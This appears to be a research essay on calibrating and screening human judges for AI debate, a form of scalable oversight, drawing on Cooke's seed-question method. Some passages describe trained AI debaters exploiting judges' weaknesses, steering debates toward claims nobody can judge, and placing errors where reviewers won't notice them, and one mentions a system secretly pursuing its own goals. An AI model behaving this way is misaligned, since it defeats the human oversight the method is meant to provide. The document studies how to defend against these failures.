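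Psychologists have looked for a general ability to know when one is right. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, judging which of two circles contained more dots, and rearranging letters and numbers in their heads. Participants rated their confidence after each answer. The researchers measured each person's average confidence and "metacognitive efficiency", or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after adjusting for skill at the task.

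People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others, and metacognitive efficiency was related across tasks in five of the six possible pairs. Other studies found weaker evidence that efficiency carries over between tasks. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared two tasks in about 470 people and found a correlation of 0.52 for overall confidence but only 0.09 for metacognitive efficiency. In *Intention offloading*, efficiency on one visual task was related to efficiency on another, but not to any measure from a memory task. The true correlation for efficiency may be higher than 0.09, because efficiency is harder to measure precisely than average confidence, and imprecise measurement weakens correlations.

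If these results apply to debate judges, a judge's general level of confidence is the habit that carries over best between subjects, and this could make their calibration worse. A judge who is equally confident in every subject can't be well calibrated in both easy and hard ones. To stay calibrated, they would have to notice which subjects were harder for them. There is much weaker evidence that people carry this ability between subjects.

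### Seed questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a more direct test in the 1980s. Government agencies and others have since used it to choose among experts on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning. It works like this:

1. Analysts write about ten "seed questions" from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.
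2. For each seed question, and for each question the analysts really want answered, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. Analysts calculate a "statistical accuracy" score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. If three of ten true values fall outside the ranges, the chance is 7%. With four it is 1%, and with five it is 0.2%.
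4. Analysts also score how narrow the ranges are and multiply the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analysts then average the remaining experts' probabilities, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Good seed questions closely resemble the real ones. For *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, researchers wrote 14 from unpublished data on subjects such as disease surveillance and eating habits. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a survey on the same topic: how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016? The answer was 200, while 48 experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

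Scores differ enormously between experts. Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine specialists estimated the damage done by invasive species in the Great Lakes. On 13 seed questions, the best two had statistical accuracy scores of 0.45 and 0.10, and the other seven scored below 0.001. The best two therefore received all the weight in the combined estimates. The expert who gave the most precise answers to the main questions had by far the worst score.

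Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts had poor calibration scores, below 0.05. To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, they shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real experts' answers. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average score should have been higher than 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies. It was higher in 20, so some experts really were better than others, at least on the questions in their study.

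### Do seed scores predict anything else?

It's much less clear that seed scores predict performance on the questions of interest, because these are usually about things nobody can observe. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later learned the answers to these questions in only two of 45 early studies and none of 33 more recent ones.

Researchers have therefore had to test seed scores against other seed questions, using some of the questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by score did better than weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger set that Cooke and colleagues analyzed, it did better in 42 of 49.

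The advantage came from narrower, more informative ranges rather than better calibration. On the remaining questions, mean statistical accuracy was 0.54 for the equally weighted average and 0.43 for the average weighted by score, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Someone who cared only about calibration would therefore have done about as well by including everybody.

The weights were also unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of them went from none of the weight to all of it depending on which three questions the researchers left out. In the San Diego study, one of the 33, weighting by score did worse than equal weighting no matter how many questions the researchers used.

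Cooke developed the method and helped write all three of these reviews. Earlier tests by other researchers were less favorable. Robert Clemen found an advantage for weighting by score in nine of 14 studies, which could have been luck, and Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. These tests left out one question at a time, which Cooke argues is unfair. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight. But if we leave out one of the tails, the first expert seems better and gets four times the weight, so the combined forecast gives that tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, if we leave out one of the heads, the forecast gives that head only a 32% chance. Cooke's criticism is sound, but the disagreement shows that the size of the advantage depends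 on how researchers measure it.

Seed questions are the most promising of these methods for choosing debate judges because they test stated probabilities on the right kind of material. But they have shown only that some experts do better than others on similar questions in the same session. Using them to choose a judge for a subclaim unlike any of the seed questions would still mean going beyond that evidence.

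Training with calibration feedback can follow such a test but can't replace it. Training often just lowers people's confidence, so researchers should first find out whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident.

### A screening procedure

The following procedure combines these findings into a way of choosing debate judges. It is a proposal, and its value is untested.

1. **Hold debates on questions with known answers.** Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest two sources of such questions for research on AI oversight: tasks that are easy for experts but hard for other people, and finished research that an AI system hasn't seen. The debaters should be AI systems that have already trained to win.
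2. **Collect the subclaims that reach the judge.** These come from the induced distribution, the mix of questions that trained debaters produce, instead of from a quiz. Take only one from each debate, so that a single misunderstanding doesn't affect many answers.
3. **Establish which subclaims are true.** Several experts should check each one with plenty of time and without seeing the debate. Researchers should then reverse half of the subclaims at random, because people tend to overrate whichever statement they see.
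4. **Ask candidates for probabilities.** They should work under the same conditions as real judges and be able to ask questions. In an informal debate that Irving and Askell describe, a judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never realized what had gone wrong.
5. **Give feedback to a random half of the candidates.** They see the answers and a table of their own calibration. The other half make the same number of judgments without feedback.
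6. **Retest everyone on a different subject.** The new subclaims should also differ in difficulty, to reveal whether a candidate has learned to judge what they know or only to say lower numbers.
7. **Choose judges by their retest scores, then check them again on fresh subclaims.** Developers should also mix known-answer subclaims into the judges' real work without saying which they are, so that they notice if performance declines.

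The retest is the most important step. If candidates who did well in the first subject do no better than others in the second, there is little reason to trust their scores on a subclaim from a third subject.

### How many answers does a judge need?

A short test can't distinguish a good judge from a fairly bad one. A perfectly calibrated judge who says 90% ten times will get eight or fewer right 26% of the time. With 100 such answers, the standard error is three percentage points, so most calibrated judges will get between 84% and 96% right.

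The table compares this judge with an overconfident one who is right only 80% of the time when they say 90%. To pass, a judge must get at least 85% of these answers right.

| Number of 90% answers | Calibrated judge fails | Overconfident judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 100 | 4% | 13% |
| 200 | 1% | 4% |

Ten seed questions are enough for Cooke's purposes partly because many experts are so overconfident. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, there is about a 95% chance that at least three of their ten ranges will miss it. Ten questions are therefore enough to exclude the worst judges, but too few to rank the good ones.

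The more candidates an organizer tests, the more will score well by luck. Suppose 200 people take a ten-question test, and all of them are right 80% of the time when they say 90%. About 21 will get all ten right. If the organizer hired those 21 as superjudges, they would be no better than the people who were rejected, and the organizer would discover this only by testing them again.

These figures also cover only one level of confidence. A judge who spreads their answers evenly over five levels would need 500 subclaims to give 100 answers at each. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent roughly 20 minutes on each question. At that rate, the test would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and the retest would take as long again. By comparison, the people in Michael and colleagues' science fiction experiment judged about 22 sessions each.

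It would be much easier to measure a group's calibration than an individual's. If 50 judges each give ten answers with 90% confidence about different subclaims, researchers have 500 answers and a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. They could soon learn, for example, that people with this background are well calibrated about whether a study's sample was large enough but overconfident about whether its results apply elsewhere. So researchers could probably identify the kinds of subclaim people judge well long before they could identify the best judges.

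### Objections to screening

**Subclaims with known answers may be easier than those without.** Experts have settled every subclaim in the test, but nobody may be able to settle the ones that matter most. People are usually more overconfident about harder questions, so the test would probably make judges look better calibrated than they are. Researchers could partly check for this by sorting the test subclaims by how long experts took to settle them. If calibration gets steadily worse as that time increases, it is probably worse still for subclaims the experts couldn't settle. But this is an extrapolation that no test with known answers can confirm.

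**Debaters may learn the weaknesses of whichever judges pass.** Irving and Askell stress the importance of how judges do against debaters who are playing well. They worried that human debaters might be unpracticed or reluctant liars, which would make judges look too good. Testing judges with trained AI debaters partly solves this problem. But the debaters will then train against the chosen judges, whose earlier scores may no longer apply. The sensible response is to keep training the debaters and retesting the judges on new subclaims until the scores stop falling. If they never stop falling, screening has failed, and it's better to find that out in debates with known answers than in real ones.

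A mixed panel might be harder to exploit, because an argument that fools one member may not fool the others. But this works only if the members have different weaknesses, and choosing them all with the same test could make them more alike.

**A calibrated judge may know nothing useful.** Screening should therefore use a score that also rewards resolution, as Cooke's method does by favoring narrow ranges. A judge who says either 90% or 10% about 100 subclaims, and is on the right side 80% of the time, is far more informative than one who always says 50%, but in a debate also gives a dishonest debater 20 confident mistakes to look for. Developers should therefore also limit how often a judge may be confidently wrong.

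**Some questions may be beyond even the best judges.** Bowkis and colleagues expect that carefully selecting and training judges will not be enough for what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A physicist with an excellent record on other questions would probably still have been confident that it existed.

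They also expect some judgments to remain this difficult after an argument is broken into subclaims. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed AI model reveals about whether a more advanced system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts disagree about such questions, and training an AI system to win human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

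Even perfect judgment of each subclaim might not be enough. If ten papers each conclude that an AI system is safe but all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine evidence that is related like this, and screening people on single subclaims would not fix that.

Their argument rests mainly on reasoning and historical examples, not on measurements of how often judges fail. They accept that breaking up a task is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, and they say how far this is true is an open question. Researchers could use the screening procedure to help answer it by asking the same people about both the subclaims and the original question and comparing their scores.

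### When a judge should decline

Irving and Askell write that if people can't judge certain kinds of question, developers can stop asking those questions and train AI systems not to pretend to know the answers. They call giving up in this way "our most powerful intervention", and they suggest training judges to recognize the limits of their own understanding.

No experiment has established when a debate judge should decline, but the evidence on calibration suggests some reasonable rules. A judge should decline if:

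- judges with similar training have done no better than chance on the most similar subclaims with known answers;
- nobody has tested judges on anything similar, and the judge can't check any of the facts on which the subclaim depends;
- the judge's probabilities for the subclaim and for its opposite add up to much more or less than 100%;
- the judge's only reason for believing the subclaim is that the other debater failed to refute it.

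A judge who declines to give a probability is reporting that their number would mean nothing. Saying 50% is different because it is an estimate, and a system that combines many probabilities will treat it as one.

A judge may also understand a subclaim well and still not be sure enough to approve it. If wrongly accepting a subclaim would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the judge should accept it only if it is more than 95% likely to be true. Judges in the science fiction debates were right less than 95% of the time even when they claimed to be that sure. When a judge isn't sure enough, the subclaim should go to someone with more time or knowledge.

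Researchers need to count refusals when they score judges. Otherwise a judge could build an excellent record by answering only easy questions, much as an intelligence analyst can write "might" when unsure. Mandel and Barnes counted vague forecasts as 50%. Scoring refusals the same way would work here, though a refusal shouldn't count as 50% in the debate itself.

Developers must also decide who wins when a judge declines to rule. If the debate counts as a draw, a dishonest debater who is losing can shift the debate to a claim nobody can judge. If the debater making the claim always loses, honest debaters will lose some arguments that are true but hard to check. For a claim that an AI system is safe, it seems better for the debater making the claim to lose, because wrongly rejecting the claim usually leads to delay. Irving and Askell likewise argue that doing nothing, or gathering more information,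 is usually a safe choice when people are uncertain. They recognize that this isn't always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must quickly steer one way or the other.
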